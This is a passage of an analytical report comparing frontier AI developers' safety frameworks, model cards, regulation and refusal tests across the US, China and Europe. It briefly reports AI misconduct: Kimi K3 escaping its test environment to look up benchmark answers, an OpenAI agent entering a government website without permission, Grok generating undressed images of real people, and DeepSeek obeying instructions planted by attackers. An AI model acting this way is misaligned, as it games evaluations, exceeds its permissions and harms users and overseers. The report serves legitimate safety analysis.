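### A stricter framework without numbers

xAI (2025) kept both limits in the version it issued on 30 December. It also stated that the framework complied with California's new law on frontier AI, and it adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The earlier framework had focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

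The next version from xAI (2026), effective 30 June, follows the terms of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is much stricter in one way, because it makes risk evaluations "a precondition for release" and lets xAI go ahead with a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its criticism applies to the earlier versions.

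But the June framework contains no numerical limits. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without stating them, so an outsider could no longer catch a release like Grok Code Fast 1. The Information noted that California's law requires large developers to follow their own safety policies, which gives any company a reason to make its policy less specific. xAI may have had other reasons for omitting the numbers, such as the limitations of the tests.

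The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, states that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but neither document gives those thresholds. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, three times the expert average given in the 2025 draft. SpaceXAI nevertheless concluded that the model would give only limited practical help to someone already trained.

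The card also reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% on a revised version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. The revision may well be fairer, but it means nobody can tell how much of the fall from 71.9% reflects a more honest model.

### Which Grok models had a card

AI Lab Watch describes Grok 4's model card as xAI's first. The company has since published one for each of its main models, including the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

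| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025, about six weeks late |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Published, possibly after release |
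| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, corrected on 17 August |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Published |

Grok 4.5 was the company's first release after its parent, SpaceX, went public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is unclear whether the model launched with a model card. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that it did not, but the article's listed author appears to be an AI program. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* exists, so at worst the company published it late, as it had done before.

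The cards have also grown, but mainly in their coverage of what the models do well. The Grok 4.6 card has about 20 pages on coding, office work, engineering and similar skills, and about 11 on safety. The institute had criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research, an ability that several other developers treat as a danger. The Grok 4.6 card includes such data, but as a selling point. An early version of the model worked through 297 ideas for making itself run faster in five hours, and three of its changes went into use.

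### The image scandal

At the end of 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly.

Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January (Common Sense Media, 2026), and the European Commission opened a case against X later that month. X first limited image generation on its network to paying users, who could still make the same kinds of images. It then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

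Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, also found that Grok's companion characters engaged in erotic role-play, and that even those designed for teenagers could become explicit over long conversations.

xAI had written in its December framework, two weeks before California acted, that having Grok on X helped it to notice risks and respond rapidly. That passage concerned severe risks such as weapons and loss of control, so the scandal doesn't show that the company broke the framework. But the harm happened in full view on a network owned by the same company, which makes the slow response hard to excuse.

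The system cards don't show whether xAI has fixed the problem. Grok 4.6 refused every request in its child-safety tests, but it produces only text, so those tests don't cover the image tools.

### The company's case

SpaceXAI argues that refusing too much is also a failure. It wants to preserve legitimate uses of its models, including scientific research and the protection of critical infrastructure. Someone defending a hospital's network, for example, may need to ask the same questions as an attacker.

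On HackerBench, a set of hacking tasks, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or ambiguous requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. If these results are representative, a latecomer has done better than the incumbents on one safety practice. Grok 4.7's developer claims that it did better still (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

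But SpaceXAI wrote HackerBench and uses it to adjust its own safeguards, while the other companies had no chance to prepare for it. They may also deliberately allow more of the ambiguous requests, since many would have honest uses. On StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to attempts to get around a model's safeguards, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 3.9% of cases, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model. It reports that they confirmed its findings on hacking skills, but it doesn't name them.

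xAI's record is therefore mixed. It now runs many of the usual tests and publishes the results, so it has adopted those practices. What it hasn't shown is that a bad result would stop a release.

### Meta's second framework

Meta published its first *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. It covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons, and started from the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. For each outcome, Meta's staff would assess whether a model gave someone the means to cause it. If the model would help significantly but not be enough by itself, Meta would rate the risk "high" and would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. If the risk was "critical", Meta would stop development.

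According to the institute, the current framework describes in more detail how Meta identifies risks and how an attack might unfold. Meta has also added provisions on loss of control, a danger the first framework left out. These changes bring Meta closer to the incumbents' frameworks. Meta has also weakened its earlier pledge to pause, a less welcome change that brings it closer to them too.

The reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework. They gave Meta a C- for the framework and a D+ for risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs on its flagship models. The first Muse model, Muse Spark, came out in April, two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Three more releases, Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, came too late to affect the grades.

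Meta also pays outsiders who find certain flaws in its systems, now including some that pose catastrophic risks. But the reviewers found that the company undermined its reasonable written whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise it. Inspectors found the fraud at Ranbaxy only because a former employee told them where to look, so a company that discourages insiders from speaking up weakens every other check on it.

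### Why Meta changed

Several things happened at Meta in little over a year, and any of them could explain its new framework. The simplest explanation is the law. The institute observed that five American developers, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. That explains why both companies wrote more, but not why only Meta rose in the ranking. Judging only by who signed the European code, one would have expected the opposite, since in July 2025 xAI signed its safety chapter and Meta refused to sign any of it.

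The new laboratory may also explain Meta's new framework. Meta Superintelligence Labs replaced much of the old leadership in 2025 and hired heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those recruits knew how the incumbents test models and write frameworks. But Meta mostly wanted them for their skill at building models, and there is no evidence that they wrote the new framework.

Meta's decision to stop releasing the weights of its best models probably mattered too. It released the weights of its Llama models but kept those of Muse Spark, so it has control over Muse Spark that it gave up with Llama. Meta needed that control to make many of the promises in an incumbent's framework.

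Closed weights alone don't explain Meta's fuller framework, however, since xAI also keeps the weights of its newest models private. They also don't explain why Meta began to cover loss of control. Most likely, the law required a fuller document, closed weights made more of it feasible, and the new staff knew what such documents usually contain. If Meta releases the weights of a future flagship model, its framework will face a much harder test.

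### Start-ups with little to test

Some of the newer American labs without a safety framework are skipping the practice, while others have no model dangerous enough to need one. METR's list of twelve published frameworks includes one from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, but none from the other companies in this table.

| Company | Founders | Early releases | Framework on METR's list |
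|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI, and two others, 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | No |
| Thinking Machines | Led by Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, 2025 | Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models, October 2025 | No |
| Reflection AI | Two former DeepMind researchers, 2024 | Asimov, a tool for understanding computer code, July 2025 | No |
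| Magic | Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro, 2022 | Announced a coding model, LTM-2-mini, in August 2024 | Yes |
| Cognition | Scott Wu and two others, 2023 | Devin, a coding agent, 2024 | No |

Safe Superintelligence has a better reason than the other labs for having no system card, because it has released no product to describe. Its lack of a safety framework is harder to justify, since frameworks such as OpenAI's also cover models in development, and thieves can steal an unreleased model. The company announced at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. If it keeps to that plan, outsiders will not get to practice testing its weaker models first.

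Thinking Machines began by helping customers adapt models that other companies had built. Those companies are mainly responsible for testing the models for dangerous skills, but adapting a model can remove its safeguards, so the most important safety practice for Thinking Machines is checking what customers do. Reflection AI announced in October 2025 that it would build open-weight frontier models. It will need to test each model before releasing it, because it can't take the weights back.

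Magic shows that a small company can write a safety framework before it needs one. In 2024 it promised to develop a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. SaferAI rated the policy among the weakest it assessed, partly because it left so much for later. Postponing the expensive work until a model is capable enough to be dangerous is sensible, but only if the company notices when a model reaches that point and then does the work.

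Cognition is the clearest example of a newer company whose models may already need a safety framework. According to the Grok 4.6 model card, Cognition's SWE-1.7 scored 54.3% on FrontierCode, a coding test that Cognition designed, compared with 64.9% for the best model listed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Coding skill doesn't translate directly into hacking skill, but the two are close enough that someone should test SWE-1.7's hacking ability.

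### Whether staff carry practices with them

If people take safety practices with them when they change jobs, companies founded by former staff of the incumbents should have similar practices. The strongest case is Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and now has the highest grade for safety.

Anthropic's founders can't have brought a safety framework with them from OpenAI, because OpenAI published its first a few months after Anthropic did. They did bring a strong concern about the risks of AI, which was part of why they left. Someone who changes labs for better pay or a more interesting project may bring the same knowledge without the same motive.

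xAI is the best case against the idea. Besides Musk, its founding team included people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. Igor Babuschkin, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Even so, xAI released its models for two years without a finished framework. Babuschkin left in August 2025, the month the framework came out, to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Mistral, whose chief executive came from DeepMind, finished last in the institute's ranking.

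Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence had released too little to show clearly whether they adopted or skipped the incumbents' safety practices. But they show how quickly people move between laboratories. Meta hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025, and two of Thinking Machines' co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. If staff reliably carried practices with them, this much movement should have made the laboratories' practices far more alike than they are.

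Practices also spread without anyone changing jobs. xAI borrowed a test for flattery from Anthropic and used AISI's free software to measure hacking skills. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized Grok 4, and xAI published its first model card about a month later. Former colleagues can shame a company into publishing its results, and new employees can show it how to run the tests. But the company's leaders decide whether to hold back a model that fails them, as Rajinder Kumar found when he took Ranbaxy's false data to its board.

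## Chinese developers: different rules at home, few published frameworks

Chinese developers can read the incumbents' safety frameworks and borrow their tests as easily as xAI did. The Chinese government also checks their chatbots before the public may use them. A Chinese company that publishes little about safety may therefore have skipped the work, or done different work and reported it only to the authorities.

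### What a company must do before release

The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, applies it to public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), the provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. It has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate, respects people's rights, is fair in commercial dealings, and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

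A Chinese company must complete the assessment before it can lawfully open such a chatbot to the public. xAI faced no timing requirement this strict in 2025, when it could launch Grok 4 and publish its test results six weeks later.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025, turns these broad aims into specific tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk in five areas: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. It covers a model's whole life, from collecting training data to monitoring users, and sets numerical pass marks for the tests. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it gives companies a detailed guide to a compulsory assessment.

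These areas concern what a model might tell an ordinary user more than what it could help an attacker do. A chatbot that insults an ethnic group or leaks personal data should fail, but no area is devoted to whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, although regulators could extend the same assessments to catastrophic risks.

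Chinese officials know about the gravest risks. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, helps publish an AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the second version's passage on weapons to be perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire some dangerous knowledge in training. One remedy the framework proposes is to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from the training data.

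However, that framework was voluntary. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels but mention frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future (*AI Safety in China #24*).

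### Rules added in 2026

Most new rules and enforcement in 2026 kept the earlier priorities. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. The internet regulator penalised several apps, including the video editor Jianying, for labelling violations, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). The government also banned AI romantic partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

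Officials were also preparing new tests and standards. In July they began building a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In April, TC260 had published six priorities for the year, including safety guardrails and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), but none was about weapons (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

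A new opinion from the Supreme People's Court may affect developers' incentives more. Under the opinion, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm its model causes only if the provider was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer must take compared with its users. A fault rule gives companies a reason to take recognised precautions. It probably gives them less reason to take precautions that no Chinese standard yet requires, because a court would find it harder to call their absence a fault.

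The catastrophic risks received more attention in the autumn. In September, the regulator highlighted loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Version 3.0 of the governance framework, released the same month, extended its guidance to AI agents and open-source models. Mills describes it as a mandate, but the two earlier versions were voluntary.

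On 3 November the state planning agency announced that it was speeding up work on an AI law, with safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*, 2026). The agency also promised transition periods to make compliance easier. The disclosure requirements would be a considerable change, but they were still only planned in November.

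### Joint promises and a model framework

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises that go further than the law. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed AI safety commitments arranged by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, using red-teaming and checks of whether the models behave as intended, and to set up ways of finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

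An updated version followed in July 2025, and five more companies signed it. The update came from a meeting convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Signatories to the new text promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is so vague that a company could claim to have kept the promise after almost any kind of test.

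In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the much more specific Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

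The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One red line for biology is that a model must not make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The framework lists public tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills that can check this. Under the framework, developers should also predict a model's abilities before training it, using the known relationship between model size and performance.

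This is very close to an incumbent's safety framework, and its publishers meant it as an example for companies to adopt. None of the large Chinese developers seems to have adopted it. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba's cloud division or DeepSeek by 3 June 2026, although Z.ai had promised one in Seoul. METR listed none from China in November.

Difficulty in copying the practice can't explain why few Chinese developers have published frameworks. A Chinese institute had already adapted the practice, and Zhang and colleagues show that it also fits Chinese law. The first two stages in China's Emergency Response Law are prevention and monitoring. Under their proposal, companies would cover prevention by deciding in advance what to do about each dangerous capability, and monitoring by testing for those capabilities regularly. They recommend that regulators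 make both compulsory.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek may test for the most serious dangers without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that the company had evaluated whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. A sceptic writing in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* traces the claim that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability tests before each release to at least one anonymous source, and puts the chance that its tests match the state of the art at less than one in five. Neither the report nor this estimate is strong evidence. But unpublished tests can't reassure outsiders or show whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

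DeepSeek has been more open about ordinary safety. In a safety report published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it rated the model by itself as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It rated R1 higher when used with DeepSeek's separate system for screening risky conversations. Anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without that system, so the lower rating better indicates what an attacker would find.

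Alibaba has two safety groups, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in its general security department. The Future of Life Institute's graders found Alibaba more open than other Chinese developers about how often its models misbehave, but they also found that neither Alibaba nor Z.ai had a clear way for employees to report concerns. This gap is serious because both companies' main safety reports go privately to the government.

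### Z.ai's delayed weights

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no other Chinese company that had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay.

Z.ai had good reason to be careful with GLM-5.3. It reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. These skills came largely from additional training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai had built much of this capability deliberately.

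Z.ai's release plan resembled Anthropic's. Selected partners would get the model first, and only verified users could use its most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai also described the gradual expansion of access in language similar to that of Anthropic's programme for Mythos. DiMaggio and Powell would call this mimetic pressure, since no Chinese rule required a staged release and Anthropic had provided an example of one.

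Z.ai restricted access to its model as Anthropic did, but only temporarily. It published the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days earlier than expected, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic can keep checking who uses Mythos for as long as it holds the weights, whereas Z.ai's controls apply only to people who use the model through Z.ai. The delay did give Z.ai more time for testing, and gave its early partners time to repair flaws in their own software.

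### Moonshot's missing training data

Moonshot tried a precaution better suited to open weights. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less skilled at hacking, then measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

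| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Programming and hacking require many of the same skills, so a company that wants an excellent coding model can't easily stop it from becoming good at hacking.

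Without the cuts, Moonshot would have ranked above its Chinese rival DeepSeek on this test. It chose to rank below, which a company that cared only about competing wouldn't have done. But the cuts offer less protection because an attacker who wants an open-weight model can use DeepSeek's, which is better at the task by Moonshot's own figures.

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny after it broke out of its restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking material from the training data may limit a model's ability to do such things, but it doesn't address why Kimi K3 tried.

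### Whether the models refuse

Outsiders can test refusals without the developers' help. The newest such test is Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), written for the research organisation FAR.AI. In July, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, and its British counterpart AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that month. An earlier CAISI report compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

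| Published | Testers | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Complied with 0.3% |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Developing attacks and breaking into a simulated network | Safeguards did not stop it |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most |
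| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks of building a working attack from a known flaw | Refused none |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more than American models and fewer than other Chinese ones |
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek's most secure model | Malicious instructions from a third party | 12 times as likely to obey as American models |

The two hacking results for GLM-5.2 are consistent because the requests differed. The 30 requests stated a criminal purpose, while the 10 tasks were technical work that a security researcher might also do. GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to recognise bad intentions when someone stated them, which few real attackers would. The low figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro also comes from direct requests, and FAR.AI found its safeguards easy to get around.

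The DeepSeek result measures the model's security more than its willingness to help criminals. In that test, the model worked as an agent for an honest user and came across instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email. Obeying them would harm the user. GLM-5.2 did much better on a later test of the same kind. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, although it was less resistant than American models to attacks that adapted to it.

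CAISI's method may also exaggerate the gap between the companies. Its safeguard tests used the American models as the public gets them, including their developers' separate filters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its own service. This is the right way to test what an attacker could do with the weights, but a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is with its own customers.

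Chinese testing has found weaknesses similar to those the American agency reported. In November 2025 the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 models for writing code from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high risk, and most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's summary. These results give less reason to suspect the American agency of bias against Chinese products, a suspicion that might arise particularly when members of Congress cite its findings in support of a ban on DeepSeek.

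Refusals matter more as models get better at hacking. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step attack on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most capable American models. So the Chinese models with the weaker safeguards were also less dangerous, though a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is still useful to an attacker who can try many times.

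Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform from inside China. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the risk levels it measured had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Improvements in refusals had apparently not kept up with other changes in the models.

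### Leaving safety to the state

Chinese developers can fairly object that Western measures of safety favour companies that publish. A company that privately gives a regulator its assessment may have done more than one that puts a promise on its website. People accept this arrangement in older industries. Patients, for example, don't expect a drug factory to publish its test results, because they trust the FDA to review them.

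This objection is weaker against the Future of Life Institute's index than it seems. One of the index's seven graders, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI. The Future of Life Institute writes that the two companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the graders apparently gave them some credit for rules the state imposed.

The objection is also weakest for the worst dangers. A confidential filing can contain everything Chinese law requires without mentioning biological weapons or loss of control, because the 31 risks don't cover them. The index calls it "complete passivity" for a company to plan for highly advanced AI by deferring entirely to government guidance. That is harsh on companies that have signed voluntary commitments, but accurate about the gap in coverage. The FDA comparison fails here too, because patients can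 trust the FDA only about what it inspects.

The answer therefore varies by practice. On harmful content, Chinese developers follow different and in some ways stricter rules than incumbents, because they must pass an assessment before release. They have skipped publishing safety frameworks, even though one from Shanghai is available to copy. We don't know whether they run serious evaluations for dangerous capabilities. They have jointly promised to test, but may not have followed through.

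Legal requirements explain much of this pattern. American companies wrote fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and Chinese companies do the content assessment that Chinese law requires. If China's planned AI law also required catastrophic-risk tests, we would expect Chinese developers to start reporting them fairly quickly.

Law can't explain why Z.ai delayed releasing its weights or why Moonshot weakened its model. Both precautions concerned hacking, and both came after foreign governments published tests showing that the company's previous model would help with hacking. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out five weeks before Z.ai announced its delay, and the joint report on Kimi K3 came out three months before Moonshot described how it had weakened its model. Outside scrutiny may have influenced the companies, but the models had also become much better at hacking in the meantime,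 which would have worried a careful developer anyway.

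## State-backed developers in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and India

France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia have all supported domestic AI developers, partly to depend less on American and Chinese models. A government that pays for a model can demand safety tests in return. But it also wants the developer to succeed, and a failed test could delay a project on which ministers have staked money and prestige.

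### Mistral and the EU's AI law

Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, according to Sifted, and the investors included Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models.

Fortune (2025) reported that well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had struggled or stopped making major models, and that a Mistral board member called the company "strategically important in Europe". A government that wants a European supplier therefore has few alternatives to Mistral. The FDA had a similar problem with Indian factories whose drugs American patients needed.

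France took Mistral's side when the EU was writing its AI law. In November 2023 negotiators were considering rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that governments should regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though criminals write malware in it. That month France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

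An obvious weakness of Mensch's comparison is that a model can find a flaw, write the attack and explain how to use it, and C can do none of these. The three governments lost the main argument, because the final law imposes binding duties on developers. France was a powerful advocate for Mistral but did not win it an exemption. In a later policy paper, Mistral again called for simpler regulation and for public and private investment in European AI infrastructure.

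### What Mistral has published about safety

Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, and its lack of a safety framework was only one of the reasons. It got an F in five areas and a D- for information sharing. The institute found no tests of whether Mistral Large 3, then the company's flagship, could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It also found no plan for monitoring the models Mistral uses internally, and no published research on preventing extreme harm.

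Mistral may have a safety framework that it hasn't published. It has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. But an unpublished framework wouldn't explain why Mistral's models also did badly in outsiders' tests.

Mistral has concentrated on giving customers tools to make its models safer. Mensch said in 2023 that providing such tools was the responsibility of companies like his, Sifted reported. In August 2026 the company released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that flags unsafe content and, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral*, outperforms models up to seven times its size. A bank could use it to screen its chatbot's output, but it won't stop an attacker, who can download one of Mistral's main models and run it without the filter.

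Mistral offered a preview of its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, through its own service on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October (Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026)). Z.ai had also waited before releasing weights, citing safety. Mistral says the preview is a way to get feedback from developers and customers, and it advertises the model's skill at coding and cybersecurity.

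### Mensch on extreme risks

Mensch thinks catastrophic risks get too much attention. He told *Le Monde* in February 2026 that warnings about them were often "distraction tactics", and that the biggest danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He also believes large companies exaggerate the risks to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in September that the American safety debate had been a cover for some competitors' "negligence". Mistral has no plans to slow down, but it gives its business customers systems for containing and monitoring AI agents, which is the remedy Mensch proposes.

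He has a point about negligence. Earlier that month, news had emerged that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission. He may also be right that some incumbents want rules that hurt newcomers, but a company's motive for warning about a danger doesn't show whether it is real. Tests for dangerous capabilities would be better evidence, and Mistral hasn't published any for Large 3.

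Mensch told a French inquiry that Mistral's models could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. Anyone can download Mistral's flagship model, while access to Mythos is restricted, so if Mensch is right, Mistral has more reason than Anthropic to test for misuse before release. He may have been exaggerating, since he was trying to persuade France not to let Mythos scan its army's code.

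Mistral also has less excuse than most state-backed developers to call its models too weak to be dangerous. Mistral says Large 4 competes with the world's strongest open models, and Mensch predicted in October that the company would catch up with the American giants within months (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026)).

Mistral may lose few sales because of a poor safety grade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. They have reason to worry, because in June the American government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. A customer who chooses Mistral because it is European, or because nobody can switch the model off, has few alternatives with better safety records.

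### The G42 and Naver frameworks

G42 is an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Naver is South Korea's largest search company. In Seoul in May 2024, both companies made the same promise as Mistral, and they kept it. Naver published a framework in June 2024, and G42 published one in February 2025.

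METR compared the frameworks in December 2025. The last row gives the scores from SaferAI's assessment.

| | G42 | Naver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological threats, hacking | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | No |
| Safeguards on deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes |
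| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | Yes | No |
| Timing of tests | Yes | Yes |
| SaferAI score | 24% | 10% |

G42's framework has every element METR looked for, as do only five others, those of Meta, Microsoft and the three incumbents. A model would reach G42's biological threshold if it enabled someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or helped to design a new and far more destructive one. The framework doesn't cover loss of control. Stelling and colleagues scored it only 25% on having an executive in charge of risk, because G42 mentions a related role without describing it in detail.

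Naver's framework is much less detailed. It was the only one of the twelve without provisions for protecting model weights. Naver also set no capability thresholds, so it has not defined what it would consider too dangerous. Instead, the company promised to test its most advanced systems for dangers every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold.

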